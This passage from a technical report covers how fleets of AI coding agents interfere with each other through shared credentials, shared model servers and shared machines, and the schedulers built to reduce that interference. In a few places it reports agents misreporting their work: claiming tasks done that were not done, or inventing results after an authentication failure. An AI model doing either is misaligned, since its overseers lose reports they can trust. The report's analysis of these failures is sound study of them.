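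The evidence for lockouts in fleets is indirect. OSV's *GHSA 25wv 8phj 8p7r*, an entry in a software vulnerability database, describes a flaw in OpenClaw, which limited login attempts for each key. Simultaneous attempts could exceed the limit before OpenClaw updated its count. Concurrency can therefore bypass such a limit as well as exhaust it, but the entry doesn't describe a fleet that locked itself out.

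If one agent's requests break a provider's rules and the provider suspends the account, the other agents on that account stop too, even though their own requests were acceptable. As with quotas, separate keys on the same account don't help. This follows from how accounts work, not from a documented case of a suspended fleet.

Revocation can be the right decision and still do wide damage. If agent A writes the shared key into a public file, the team should revoke it at once, but that also cuts off the other nine agents and any safety check that uses the key. Sharing also makes a leak more likely to affect everyone. Let $q$ be the probability that a given agent leaks its key in a month, and assume that leaks are independent. With separate keys, the expected number of agents stopped is $nq$. With one shared key, any leak stops all $n$ agents, so the expected number is

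$$n\,\big[1 - (1 - q)^n\big] \approx n^2 q$$

when $nq$ is small. For ten agents and $q = 0.01$, that is about 0.96 agents a month instead of 0.1. The prospect of stopping the whole fleet also gives a team a reason to put off revoking a leaked key, during which time anyone who found it can use it.

Routine account changes can also revoke credentials. According to InventiveHQ's *how to fix oauth token has expired*, a Claude Code refresh token is invalidated everywhere when the user changes the password or signs out of the Claude website, or when an administrator ends sessions. A developer who signs out to repair one agent may therefore disconnect the other agents.

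### Finding the responsible agent

Some access tokens contain a field that names the party for whom the program acts. Under IETF rules, this field should identify the person who authorised the login, or the application if no person was involved. Ten agents that use one developer's login therefore all appear in a service's records as that developer. With a shared API key, the provider can likewise link a call to the key but not to the agent that sent it.

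The team can compare the service's records with each agent's own log. This is slow when ten agents make calls within the same few seconds, and impossible if the agent's container is gone along with its log. Error messages may also point to the wrong agent. In the refresh race, A's renewal fails because of a request B sent, so an engineer who examines only the agent that reported the error will find no mistake. After a suspension, the team may be unable to show the provider which agent broke the rules or that it has removed that agent.

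### What agents do after an authentication error

When a service refuses its credential, an agent should usually stop, save its work, and tell a person which credential failed and on which service. If another process may have renewed the login, the agent's software should first reload the stored copy and try once more, as the corrected Codex does. The agent should not look for another key on the machine, because the refusal may be a deliberate block.

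*PALADIN* (2025), which trains agents to recover from failed tool calls, includes a table of recovery steps for each type of error. For 401 and 403 errors, the steps address expired tokens and missing permissions, and the table lists revoked credentials and a wrongly set clock as possible causes of persistent errors. Renewing an expired token is sensible for an agent that runs alone, but if ten agents in a fleet independently renew using the same refresh token, they create a race condition.

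The software around the model sometimes misclassifies authentication failures before the model can respond to them. *Improved token refresh handling to address "Re-connecting" behavior* describes a version of Codex that treated expired, used and revoked refresh tokens as temporary faults and retried them repeatedly. After the change, Codex treated these errors as permanent and told the user how to fix them. Claude Code's remote sessions had the opposite fault and asked for a new login after temporary errors that a retry would have fixed. Anthropic also fixed a bug in which Claude Code never asked for a new login because some servers, including Slack's, reported the failure with status code 200, which normally means success.

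When the error does reach the model, the model may repeat the forbidden call or invent its result. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) studied how errors in agent traces lead to further errors by using a model to repair one step and checking whether later errors disappeared. Their repair rule for unauthorised calls is to stop retrying, request credentials and not fabricate output. The rule shows which behaviour they wanted to remove, but not how often it occurs.

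*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that some agents claimed to have finished work they had not done. In one exchange about expired tokens, the agent said it would check which support engineers were available, then made a tool call that listed directories. The paper notes that simulated data may have encouraged agents to act out tasks instead of doing them. The evaluation did not specifically test authentication errors, so it did not measure how often agents invent results after a 401.

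### Separate credentials or a broker

If each agent has its own login, no two agents hold the same refresh token, so they cannot race to refresh it. The team can revoke one login and leave the others working, and can tell the agents apart in the service's records if they also have separate identities. OpenClaw (2026) recommends separate agents with separate credentials for people who want to keep personal and work use apart. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can keep a separate login or key in each configuration directory. However, logins to the same account still share its quota and its risk of suspension.

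Short lifetimes reduce the harm from a leak, since a stolen credential soon expires, but they make the fleet more dependent on the service that issues new ones. Suppose credentials last $L$ hours, agents renew only at expiry, and the renewals are spread evenly over time. An outage of $D$ hours at the issuer then stops a fraction

$$\min\left(1, \frac{D}{L}\right)$$

of the fleet. A two-hour outage stops every agent with one-hour credentials, but only a twelfth of those with 24-hour credentials. If agents renew halfway through the lifetime, none loses access in an outage shorter than the remaining half.

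One such outage occurred on 25 June 2026, when trouble with access tokens affected Codex's desktop, web, API, command-line and code-editor versions at the same time, according to OpenAI's *Users may encounter issues using access token with Codex* (2026). OpenAI applied a mitigation, began monitoring, and declared the problem resolved three hours later. The notice doesn't give the cause or the number of users affected.

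A broker is a program that renews one login for the whole fleet. It alone holds the refresh token, and it gives the agents only access tokens. A simpler approach, used by OpenClaw, is to lock the login file so that only one process can renew at a time. Each process must reread the file after acquiring the lock. Otherwise, if another process renewed the login while it was waiting, it will send the old token.

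The broker is vulnerable during a renewal. *OAuth refresh token invalidated after gateway restart*, a repost of an OpenClaw bug report, describes a gateway that restarted during a renewal. The server had already used up the old refresh token, but the gateway had not stored the new one, so later requests failed until someone logged in by hand. A server fault can have the same result. In *520 during refresh_token rotation permanently orphans the offline access token*, a Shopify developer worries that the server could use up a token and then fail before its reply arrives. The client can't tell whether the renewal went through, and sending the old token again may look like theft.

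A grace period, during which the old token still works, protects against lost replies and near-simultaneous renewals. The agent platform SAM, which acts as a broker for Codex sessions that share a login, allows five minutes. A thief with the old token can also use it during that time. The grace period would not help a process that has kept an outdated token in memory for days, as could happen with the Codex fault that Chen corrected.

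For most automated jobs, OpenAI recommends API keys instead of renewable logins. Giving each agent its own key avoids the race and the need for a broker, but a thief can keep using a key with no expiry date until someone notices the leak. A broker makes more sense where a service offers only personal logins, if the broker saves each new token before handing out access and records which agent received access.

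## Shared model servers, cache eviction and delay

Agents with separate accounts can still delay each other if the same machines run their model. An overloaded server often responds more slowly without returning an error. The delay can be far larger than the extra load would suggest, because agents compete for the server's memory as well as its computing time.

### What the server keeps for each agent

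A server handles each call in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for every token in the key-value (KV) cache. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, using the cache at every step. Generating tokens for only one agent would leave most of a GPU (the chip that runs most models) idle, so the server batches calls from many agents and generates their tokens together. With continuous batching, a new call joins the batch as soon as another finishes. The memory available for KV caches limits how many calls can run together, as Tiwari, Peter and colleagues explain in *CacheWise* (2026).

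An agent's next prompt usually repeats the last one and adds to it, so servers keep the cache after a call ends. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions of Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers. In a typical call, about 119,000 tokens came from the cache, 875 were new, and the model produced 214. Without the cache, the server would have to process more than a hundred times as many tokens before the model could start its answer.

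These caches are large. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the lifecycle*, calculate that a 258,000-token Codex context takes up 93 gigabytes in the model GLM-4.7. That is more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100, a common data-centre GPU. If agent $i$ needs a cache of size $d_i$ and the server has room for $M$, every agent can keep its cache as long as

$$\sum_i d_i \le M$$

The sum includes agents that are waiting for a tool, because they will need their caches when they return.

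### Eviction while an agent waits

Suppose agent A is running the project's tests. It sends nothing to the server while they run, but its cache still occupies memory. Agent C then sends a long prompt when the memory is full. Widely used server programs such as vLLM and SGLang make room by evicting the least recently used cache, which is A's. When the tests finish, A sends its history plus a few hundred new tokens, and the server has to process the whole history again along with the new tokens. If agent B is now waiting for a tool, the server may evict B's cache to make room for A's.

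This can turn a small excess of agents into a total loss of caching. Suppose a server has room for four equal caches and five agents take turns in a fixed order. The first four calls fill the memory, and then:

| Call | Agent | Caches in memory when the call arrives | Cache evicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 3, 4, 5, 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 4, 5, 1, 2 | 4 |

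The server always evicts the cache of the agent that will return next, so every return is a miss, whereas with four agents none would be.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, measured prefill time for a small model with 8 billion parameters. With a history of about 21,600 tokens, prefill took about 2 seconds after a cache miss and 0.15 seconds after a hit. At those rates, a round of calls from four agents needs 0.6 seconds of prefill if every call hits, and a round from five needs 10 seconds, about 17 times as long, if every call misses.

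In this example, evicting the most recently used cache instead would make three out of four returns cache hits, because the agent that has just finished a call is the last to come back. Real agents are less regular, but Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replayed recorded sessions from Codex and two production coding agents. Between 71 and 95 percent of evictions under the usual rule removed a cache that an agent needed sooner than the one that replaced it. On average, 28.1 percent of input tokens came from the cache, compared with 82.8 percent when the requests ran one at a time.

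The reversed rule can indefinitely keep caches of text that an agent will never send again, such as a long history that the agent has replaced with a summary. In one Codex test, its hit rate was 20.8 percent, compared with 36.1 percent for the usual rule. It worked well only after Fu and colleagues also changed the agents' software to signal to the server which text was no longer in use. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the work needed after each miss. Later tokens take more work to reprocess than earlier ones, so the server keeps any opening text that several agents share and then evicts from the beginning of the remaining history. The average wait for the first token of an answer was up to 60 percent shorter than with SGLang.

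### Admitting agents instead of single calls

Repeated eviction and reprocessing is called thrashing. *CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes three phases in a large run of agents on DeepSeek-V3. During warm-up, the agents' histories were short and overlapped, and the hit rate approached 90 percent. In the middle phase, the histories had grown, the memory was 80 to 100 percent full, and the hit rate collapsed. In the last phase, some agents finished and released their memory, so the hit rate partly recovered. The middle phase took up more than 90 percent of the run time, and reprocessing evicted text accounted for 49.1 percent of the end-to-end latency. Both figures come from this one trace, so other workloads may spend much less time thrashing.

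Limiting simultaneous calls, as HiveMind does, doesn't address the cause of the evictions. If the server in the five-agent example accepted only two calls at a time, all five agents would still take turns, and their histories still wouldn't fit in four places. CONCUR limits how many agents may be partway through their work. Before each model call, an agent's software requests permission from a controller, which admits the agent or pauses it. The controller pauses agents only between steps, so they lose no work, and resumes them when there is room. In the example, four agents would run with a cache hit on every return while the fifth waited for one of them to finish.

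A fixed limit works poorly because agents' histories grow. Thirty agents may fit in memory at the start of a job and overflow it an hour later. CONCUR therefore adjusts the limit by additive increase and multiplicative decrease, as HiveMind does, but it responds to the state of the cache instead of latency. It raises the limit by two agents when less than 20 percent of the cache memory is in use. It halves the limit when more than 50 percent is in use and the hit rate is below 20 percent.

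Chen and colleagues compared the time to complete a batch of agent tasks under four arrangements, all based on SGLang:

| Model | Batch size | GPUs | No limit | Limit on calls | Evicted caches moved to ordinary memory | CONCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 256 | 8 | 1,480 s | 2,049 s | 976 s | 362 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 256 | 4 | 2,213 s | 1,089 s | 1,678 s | 757 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 256 | 2 | 2,527 s | 1,383 s | 1,112 s | 846 s |
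| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | 16 | 873 s | 861 s | 2,559 s | 521 s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32 | 16 | 1,226 s | 1,367 s | 2,277 s | 1,018 s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40 | 16 | 3,877 s | 2,903 s | 2,320 s | 2,043 s |

CONCUR was fastest on all six jobs. Its largest throughput gains were 4.09 times on Qwen3-32B and 1.90 times on DeepSeek-V3, and its smallest was 1.20 times. Limiting calls made two jobs slower than having no limit. Moving evicted caches to the machine's main memory also slowed two jobs, even though hit rates on DeepSeek-V3 stayed above 96 percent in a related test. The transfers queued because many agents' caches had to travel over the same connection to the GPUs.

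The gains depend heavily on the controller's settings. When the lower memory threshold was 10 percent instead of 20, the job that had taken 362 seconds took 2,894, about twice as long as with no control. The controller probably admitted too few agents, since it adds more only when memory use is below that threshold. Chen and colleagues used the same settings for both models, which is reassuring, but a team with different agents might have to find its own settings.

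*ThunderAgent* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another system built on the same idea. The researchers first measured how much thrashing increased latency without the system. They used vLLM to run GLM-4.6 on eight H100 GPUs for SWE-Agent, a coding agent fixing bugs from the SWE-Bench Lite benchmark. As they increased the number of parallel agents, latency rose to as much as 7.14 times its level without thrashing. This was the worst point in the series, so latency would be lower on a moderately loaded server.

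When memory runs short, ThunderAgent pauses agents that are waiting for tools before those using the model. It starts with the waiting agents that have the shortest histories, because the computation needed to reprocess a history grows roughly with the square of its length. In serving tests, it completed 1.48 to 3.58 times as many steps per minute as vLLM.

Thrashing can also set in abruptly. In another test by Kang and colleagues, the server could move evicted caches to ordinary memory. Median latency was about 10 seconds at moderate load and about 30 seconds with 160 agents. Adding 20 percent more agents, for a total of 192, raised it to about 70 seconds.

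### From batch jobs to live fleets

CONCUR's results concern batch jobs, such as running a benchmark or generating training data. In these jobs nobody is waiting for a particular agent, so only the total time matters, and pressure on the cache eases as agents finish. Kang and colleagues tested serving as well as training, but they too used fixed numbers of parallel agents. In a live fleet, new agents keep arriving, so thrashing can continue indefinitely.

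Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, replayed recorded agent sessions on a server with two GPUs. With 3.3 new sessions a minute, the median wait for the first token was about 0.2 seconds. They then doubled the arrival rate for ten minutes. After arrivals returned to normal, the median wait reached about 60 seconds, and service stayed degraded for the remaining hour of the test. The server completed 80 percent as many calls as in a run without the surge, but its goodput, which counts only work done with acceptable service, fell from 138 to 17 sessions an hour. The server recovered within twenty minutes from a smaller surge of 33 percent.

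This is a metastable failure, like the overloads that retries sustain, but it needs no retries. Slow calls keep each agent in the system for longer, so more agents are present at once. Their combined histories outgrow the cache, and calls become slower still. Huang and Liu express the average number of agents present as

$$N = \lambda T (Z + R)$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of agents arriving per second, $T$ the number of calls each one makes, $Z$ the average time between calls and $R$ the average response time. In their main experiment, $\lambda = 0.035$, $T = 25$ and $Z = 5$ seconds, and the memory held about 18 average histories. With responses of 4 seconds, about eight agents are present. If responses take longer than about 16 seconds, more than 18 agents are present and their histories no longer fit, even though they are arriving no faster than before.

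Huang and Liu also made a comparison that reveals failure coupling. In each of 12 pairs of runs, the same agents arrived at the same times, but one run had extra arrivals for five minutes. The server became persistently slow in 11 of the runs with the burst and 2 of those without. In 7 of those 11 runs, all the extra agents had finished by the end, but the cache hit rate was still only 10 to 12 percent, so the burst was still slowing later agents after its own load was gone.

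*CONCUR*'s central idea seems to carry over to live fleets. In *Inside the Trap*, Valse and Jannesari (2026) sent a burst of 200 sessions to SGLang and vLLM servers. In all 30 runs, the cache then remained useless until the run ended about two hours later. Limiting the number of active sessions prevented this in another 30 runs, and it rescued all nine servers where they imposed the limit after the collapse. Slowing the admission of new agents is less effective, because the agents already present keep displacing each other's cached data. In Huang and Liu's experiments, it rescued only one of seven matched runs, whereas suspending agents already at work rescued all seven.

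The speed-ups from batch jobs carry over less well to a live fleet, because its users also care how long each agent waits. The live experiments also have limits. Valse and Jannesari used synthetic sessions and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Huang and Liu mostly did the same. Lu and colleagues replayed real agent traces, but on a small server.

Slow tools can start the same loop without any extra agents. When Valse and Jannesari added 30 seconds to every tool call for half an hour, the model server collapsed in all three runs and did not recover. An overload on the office server where the team's agents run their commands could therefore disrupt a model server that had plenty of spare capacity.

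Large commercial services show little sign of thrashing. In the Claude Code and Codex sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, 95.7 percent of input tokens came from the cache, and most misses came after a person had paused before replying. *TokTier* (2026) found in the same data that the average cached share of a prompt was 96 percent after gaps of less than a minute and 17 percent after gaps of more than an hour. Thrashing would also have caused many misses after short tool calls. These averages could still hide periods of much lower hit rates, and they cover only two companies' services. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found in logs from another production system that hit rates differed sharply between models, though that may partly reflect how people used them.

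A team that hosts its own model has more reason to worry. The GPU that handled prefill in Lu and colleagues' experiment could cache 1.09 million tokens. Ten coding agents with typical histories of 120,000 tokens would need 1.2 million. The hit rate would probably decline only a little, because Lu and colleagues saw it drop sharply when the combined histories reached about twice the cache size. About 18 such agents would reach that point with the same model and GPU.

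### How delay becomes a timeout

Client software commonly stops waiting for a call after a set time. Suppose the ten agents' software gives up if no token arrives within 60 seconds. On Lu and colleagues' healthy server, where the median wait was 0.2 seconds, almost no calls would time out. After the surge, about half would. The agents' software would report those calls as failed, even though the server was still working and had rejected none of them.

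If the software retries three times and half of all attempts time out, a call fails for good with probability $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$, by the same formula as for rejected calls. An agent that needs 40 more calls then gets through all of them with probability

$$\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^{40} \approx 0.08$$

This is only a rough guide, because one slow attempt makes the next more likely to be slow. Retries can also make the delay worse, because a server that discards its work on an abandoned call has to reprocess the same history for the next attempt.

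A longer limit would avoid these errors, but a one-minute wait on each of 40 calls would add 40 minutes to a task that may have its own deadline. Pausing agents also creates long waits. In Valse and Jannesari's rescues, the average wait for a paused session ranged from about six to more than nine minutes. The timer for a model call should therefore start only once the controller has admitted the agent, as with queued commands.

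### Whether load changes what a model says

A busy server can also return a different answer from an idle one. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

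To choose each token, a model computes a score for every candidate, and each score depends on many sums. The GPU programs that do this arithmetic, called kernels, may divide up the sums differently when the server processes eight calls together instead of one, which changes the scores very slightly. Usually this has no effect, but if two candidates are almost tied, a different one may score highest. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer can then diverge. This can happen even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

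When a server batches calls, each call keeps its own context, which includes no text from the other calls. By contrast, several questions in one prompt share a context, so the content of one question can influence the answer to another.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, examined whether batching affects a model's refusal of harmful requests. Kadadekar gave a model the same prompt under different server conditions at temperature 0 and checked whether its answer changed between refusing and complying. Ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions served as controls. The paper combines four studies, mostly of small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

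One study kept the batch size at eight and varied the other prompts in the batch. It detected no overall effect across 14,250 records, but it could only detect differences of 4.7 percentage points or more, so a smaller effect remains possible. Only 31 answers changed between refusing and complying, and 28 of these changed from refusal to compliance, the unsafe direction. Server records confirmed that prompts had shared a batch in only 22.1 percent of cases, which makes the lack of an overall effect less convincing.

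Two other studies varied the number of calls in the batch, which is more relevant to a fleet because batches grow with load. In the first, with three models, automatic scoring found that 0.51 percent of safety answers changed, compared with 0.14 percent of control answers. Many of these changes were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. A reviewer checked 63 apparent changes and judged 17 to be real, which reduced the estimated overall rate to about 0.16 percent. In the second study, with 15 models, the rate of change in safety answers ranged from zero to 2.39 percent. In that study, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way, so the unsafe tendency among the 31 changes is not a general rule.

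The fourth study tested the rounding explanation directly. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts from the three-model study whose answers had appeared to change. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 answers changed. With batch-invariant kernels, which do the arithmetic in the same way whatever the batch size, none did. This is strong evidence that rounding caused those 22 changes. The rerun did not include the 31 changes from the study of batch contents, so it doesn't show what caused them.

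One agent's load could thus, in rare cases, change whether another agent's model refuses a request, with no error or delay to reveal the change. The evidence so far comes from small models at temperature 0. Many agents instead choose tokens partly at random, so their answers to borderline requests can vary between runs even on an idle server.

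## Shared machines and contention between agents' tools

Even when the model server has capacity for every agent, the agents' commands can compete for resources on the office server where they run. A large build started by one agent can slow another agent's tests or stop them before they finish.

### Containers and memory limits

Containers keep the ten agents' files and processes (running programs) apart, but they all get their memory and processor time from the same kernel, the core of the server's operating system. Docker is a widely used program for running containers. Its *Resource constraints* page explains that a container has no resource limits by default and can take as much memory as the kernel will give it.

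When memory runs short, the kernel first discards copies of files that it can read again from disk. It may also move data to swap, which is disk space used as slow extra memory. If this doesn't free enough, the kernel kills a process, and any process on the server is a candidate. It tends to pick one that uses a lot of memory, which may not be the one that caused the shortage. Suppose agent A's tests have used a steady 6 gigabytes of a 16-gigabyte server for half an hour. Agent B then starts a build that grows to 5 gigabytes, and the other agents are using the rest. The kernel may kill A's tests, so A gets a failed test run although nothing is wrong with its code.

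Limits on each container can prevent this. Under a hard limit, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, the kernel kills a process if a group of processes reaches the limit and the kernel can't reduce its use. It kills only inside that group. Ten hard limits of 1.5 gigabytes would therefore confine each shortage to the agent that caused it, but a build that needs 4 gigabytes would fail even on an otherwise idle server. A soft limit never triggers a kill. When a group exceeds it, the kernel slows the group's processes and reclaims their memory aggressively. (Docker's own soft limit takes effect only when the whole server is short of memory.)

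A shortage of processor time does less harm than a shortage of memory. If ten commands each try to use every processor core, the kernel switches between them and each takes up to ten times as long, but they all finish unless they time out. The kernel can take a core from a process and give it back a moment later without losing anything, but it can't do the same with memory, because memory holds data that the process still needs.

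### How much memory agents use

The best measurements of agents' resource demand come from Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*. They ran Claude Code on 144 software engineering tasks, 33 with the model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash. Each task ran in its own container, without resource limits, on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. The agent program itself held steady at about 185 megabytes. The commands it ran added bursts that lasted one to two seconds, and the most demanding tasks peaked at 2 to 4 gigabytes. In the most extreme case, a task on a medical imaging library, memory use peaked at 4,060 megabytes, 15.4 times its average of 264.

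Processor use averaged only 13 percent of one core with Haiku and 8 percent with GLM, so Zheng and colleagues consider memory the main limit on how many agents can share a machine. If each agent had its peak of 2 to 4 gigabytes reserved, a machine with 128 gigabytes could run 32 to 64 agents, which together would use less than 36 percent of its processor capacity.

A rough calculation shows how rarely peaks need to coincide to cause trouble. Suppose each of the ten agents needs 4 gigabytes for 2 percent of the time and 185 megabytes otherwise. Three simultaneous peaks fit on a 16-gigabyte server, but four don't. If the peaks are independent, the probability that at least four coincide at a given moment is

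$$\sum_{j=4}^{10} \binom{10}{j}\,(0.02)^j\,(0.98)^{10-j} \approx 0.00003$$

This is about one second in every nine hours of work. Most tasks need far less than 4 gigabytes, so the true risk is usually lower. But if the team starts all ten agents at once on similar work, their peaks are not independent, because the agents may all reach the test stage together.

In 85 percent of the Haiku tasks and 97 percent of the GLM tasks, the agent also ran a test command at least three times in a row, and one agent did so 56 times. Zheng and colleagues call these "retry loops", but they are not evidence of contention, because the containers had no limits and the machine had ample memory. Programmers also run tests repeatedly while fixing a bug. The loops do add load, however. They took up 7 percent of execution time with Haiku and 21 percent with GLM, and in the worst case left 502 megabytes of memory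 unreleased.

### Slowing agents down instead of killing them

Zheng and colleagues built a control program, also called AgentCgroup, that puts each command in its own group and slows or freezes low-priority work when memory runs short. It is designed to avoid killing processes, which can destroy an agent's progress.

The test of the controller replayed three recorded patterns of memory use at 50 times their original speed. Together, the three processes needed up to 1,233 megabytes, but only 1,100 were available. Without the controller, the kernel killed one of the two low-priority processes. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority one took 2.8 percent longer. This shows that throttling can work, but one killed process out of three is too few to estimate a failure rate, and the test involved no live agents.

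Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, object that fixed thresholds avoid crashes but make work take much longer. They gave AgentCgroup's low-demand class a soft limit of 400 megabytes and ran a batch of scientific data-analysis tasks on a virtual machine with four processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. The batch took 293.4 minutes, compared with 43.4 minutes with no control, even including the time to rerun crashed tasks. Commands that needed more than 400 megabytes spent most of their time waiting while the kernel reclaimed memory that they immediately needed again. Raising the threshold removed the stalls but brought back the crashes.

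The original trial was unlikely to reveal this problem. It used the same 400-megabyte limit, but the two low-priority processes peaked at 406, so the limit barely affected them. However, the size of the slowdown may depend heavily on how Zhang and colleagues set up the controller. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of AgentCgroup on a much larger machine. Its command completion rate was within 11 percent of the rate under a policy that admitted new agents until the machine was full. The objection to a badly chosen threshold still holds, but throttling does not generally cause a sevenfold slowdown.

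### TenonAgent

TenonAgent, Zhang and colleagues' system, makes most of its decisions between an agent's actions. While an agent waits for the model, its container does almost no work but may still hold memory from earlier commands. TenonAgent can save the agent's files, delete the container and build a new one when the next command arrives. It does this only if no later step depends on a process that is still running, such as a background web server. In tests with live agents, 93.4 percent of the pauses in software tasks and all of the pauses in data-analysis tasks met this condition.

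Before each command starts, a statistical model predicts its average and peak memory use from the command and the agent's recent history. TenonAgent then charges the command against a shared budget:

$$\text{charge} = (1 - \alpha)\,M_{\text{avg}} + \alpha\,M_{\text{peak}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the budget already in use, capped at 1. A command with a predicted average of 300 megabytes and a predicted peak of 1,500 counts as 300 on an empty machine and 900 when half the budget is in use. The system therefore runs many commands together while there is room and admits new ones more sparingly as the machine fills.

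The model missed 17 percent of the commands that used more than a gigabyte of memory, so TenonAgent also checks memory every 100 milliseconds while commands run. When little is left, it withholds processor time from most of the containers whose memory use is growing, and in the most severe state it lets at most one of them run. A paused process keeps the memory it has but can't request more. This delays commands that a memory shortage could otherwise end.

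A controller outside the kernel seems fast enough for bursts that last one to two seconds, although Zheng and colleagues had argued that it reacts too slowly because it needs tens of milliseconds. Such a controller does need a memory reserve, because the fastest growth they measured, about 3 gigabytes a second, would add 300 megabytes between two of TenonAgent's checks. When Zhang and colleagues made the reserve very small, some tasks failed again.

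TenonAgent finished the data-analysis batch in 7.9 minutes, 5.5 times as fast as running it without control. On a machine with twice the processors and memory, the advantage nearly vanished for another workload (9.3 minutes against 9.6), as one would expect when there is little contention to manage. A further test removed or weakened one part of the system at a time, with 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Version | Out-of-memory events | Time for the batch |
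|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 | 1,276 s |
| No admission control | 1 | 1,489 s |
| No control of memory growth | 3 | 1,841 s |
| Containers never deleted | 2 | 1,845 s |
| Prediction from the command alone | 0 | 2,441 s |
| Prediction from recent use alone | 2 | 1,706 s |

Prediction from the command alone tended to overestimate memory use. It prevented every crash but nearly doubled the time, because commands waited for unused memory. There were few out-of-memory events, so the differences in time are a better guide to how much each part contributes.

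Most of these tests replayed recorded agents, which issued the same commands whatever happened. Zhang and colleagues also ran live agents five times in each condition. With TenonAgent, the batches finished sooner and accuracy was about the same. All the tests reran crashed tasks up to five times, so contention would appear mainly as lost time. A team whose software doesn't rerun crashed tasks would lose results as well as time.

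### ToolSched

Zou and colleagues' scheduler, ToolSched, leaves containers in place and controls when each command starts. The agent must state how much memory, processor time and disk access a command will need. The command then waits in a queue until enough of each is free.

The scheduler treats memory as a hard resource. It starts a command only if the command's full memory estimate fits into the unreserved memory, and it keeps that memory reserved until the command ends. Processor time and disk access are soft resources. The scheduler lets commands overbook them slightly because doing so only causes some delay. Without this allowance, a command that needed more processor time than the server has could wait forever.

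Models estimate memory poorly. The agents' estimates were wrong by 420 megabytes on average, so ToolSched multiplies each new estimate $D$ by a correction based on the last $k = 256$ commands:

$$D' = D \cdot \left(\prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{P_j}{D_j}\right)^{1/k}$$

where $D_j$ is the estimate for an earlier command and $P_j$ its measured peak. If commands typically use half of what agents request, the scheduler halves the next request. This reduced the average error to 43 megabytes. The correction removes a general bias but can't anticipate an unusual command, so shortages remain possible.

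When one occurs, ToolSched looks for the command that caused it instead of assuming that the command that failed is responsible. It scores each running command by dividing the memory used beyond the estimate by the time the command has been running, and it stops the command with the highest score. Suppose A's build requested 500 megabytes and has reached 2,500 after 20 seconds, while B's tests requested 1,000 and have reached 1,100 after 100 seconds. A's score is 100 megabytes a second and B's is 1, so ToolSched stops the build and puts it back in the queue with a request for 2,500 megabytes, without returning an error to either agent.

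The table gives fuller results for the experiment described earlier, which ran 75 tasks on a machine with 4 gigabytes of memory:

| Method | Tasks passed | Total time | Commands per second | Average memory use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks at once, no scheduling | 64 of 75 | 3,392 s | 0.462 | 15% |
| Each task's peak reserved throughout | 75 of 75 | 6,837 s | 0.285 | 13% |
| ToolSched | 75 of 75 | 3,254 s | 0.598 | 37% |

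Reservation was slow because it held each task's peak memory even while the agent was waiting for the model. A team that cares more about reliability than speed could use reservation and do without estimates, queues and rollback.

Zou and colleagues have yet to report statistics from repeated runs. They used Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its maintainers have since reset the time, processor and memory allowances in version 4.0 so that they no longer affect scores. Zou and colleagues also recorded the agents' interactions so that they could replay them. A replayed agent can't change its plan after a failed command. To the extent that the comparison relies on replays, it shows which commands succeed under contention but not whether a live agent would have recovered from the failures or made them worse.

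A drop in success on a shared machine can also have causes other than contention. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agent systems streams of tasks to manage in one workspace with four processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. With 20 tasks, the five systems scored 13 to 23 percentage points lower than when they did the same tasks one at a time. One system never exceeded the memory allowance and another exceeded it in 40 percent of trials, but much of the loss came from tasks that the systems never started or didn't finish in time.

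### Undoing an interrupted command

Stopping a command partway can leave files half written, so running it again isn't always safe. ToolSched has the agent declare whether each command is idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. It reruns idempotent commands directly, but for the others it first restores the container's files from a snapshot taken just before the command started. The snapshots delayed commands by 54 milliseconds on average, though one took almost 30 seconds. ToolSched had to recover containers for 9 of 1,946 commands.

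This depends on the agent's declaration. If the agent wrongly marks a script that adds rows to a data file as idempotent, the second run may duplicate some of the rows, with no indication to the agent that there was a first run.

The snapshot also omits the memory of running processes. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that if a system restores only the files, a process that is still running may hold data that no longer matches them. ToolSched instead restarts background processes with recovery commands that the agent supplied in advance. For example, if an agent runs a test database that keeps its records in memory, the recovery command can restart the database, but the records from earlier steps are lost unless the command also reloads them.

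Li and colleagues' system, TideSand, avoids this mismatch by saving files and process memory together, but this uses more resources. It therefore takes such checkpoints only before commands likely to overload the machine. In tests, it took them before less than 3 percent of commands and rolled back fewer than 0.5 percent.

Restoring a container from a snapshot does not undo what a command did outside the container. If the command had already sent an email or published a software package, rerunning it may do so again. The same duplication may occur when an agent loses the reply to its first attempt and tries again.

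### When slow commands give wrong results

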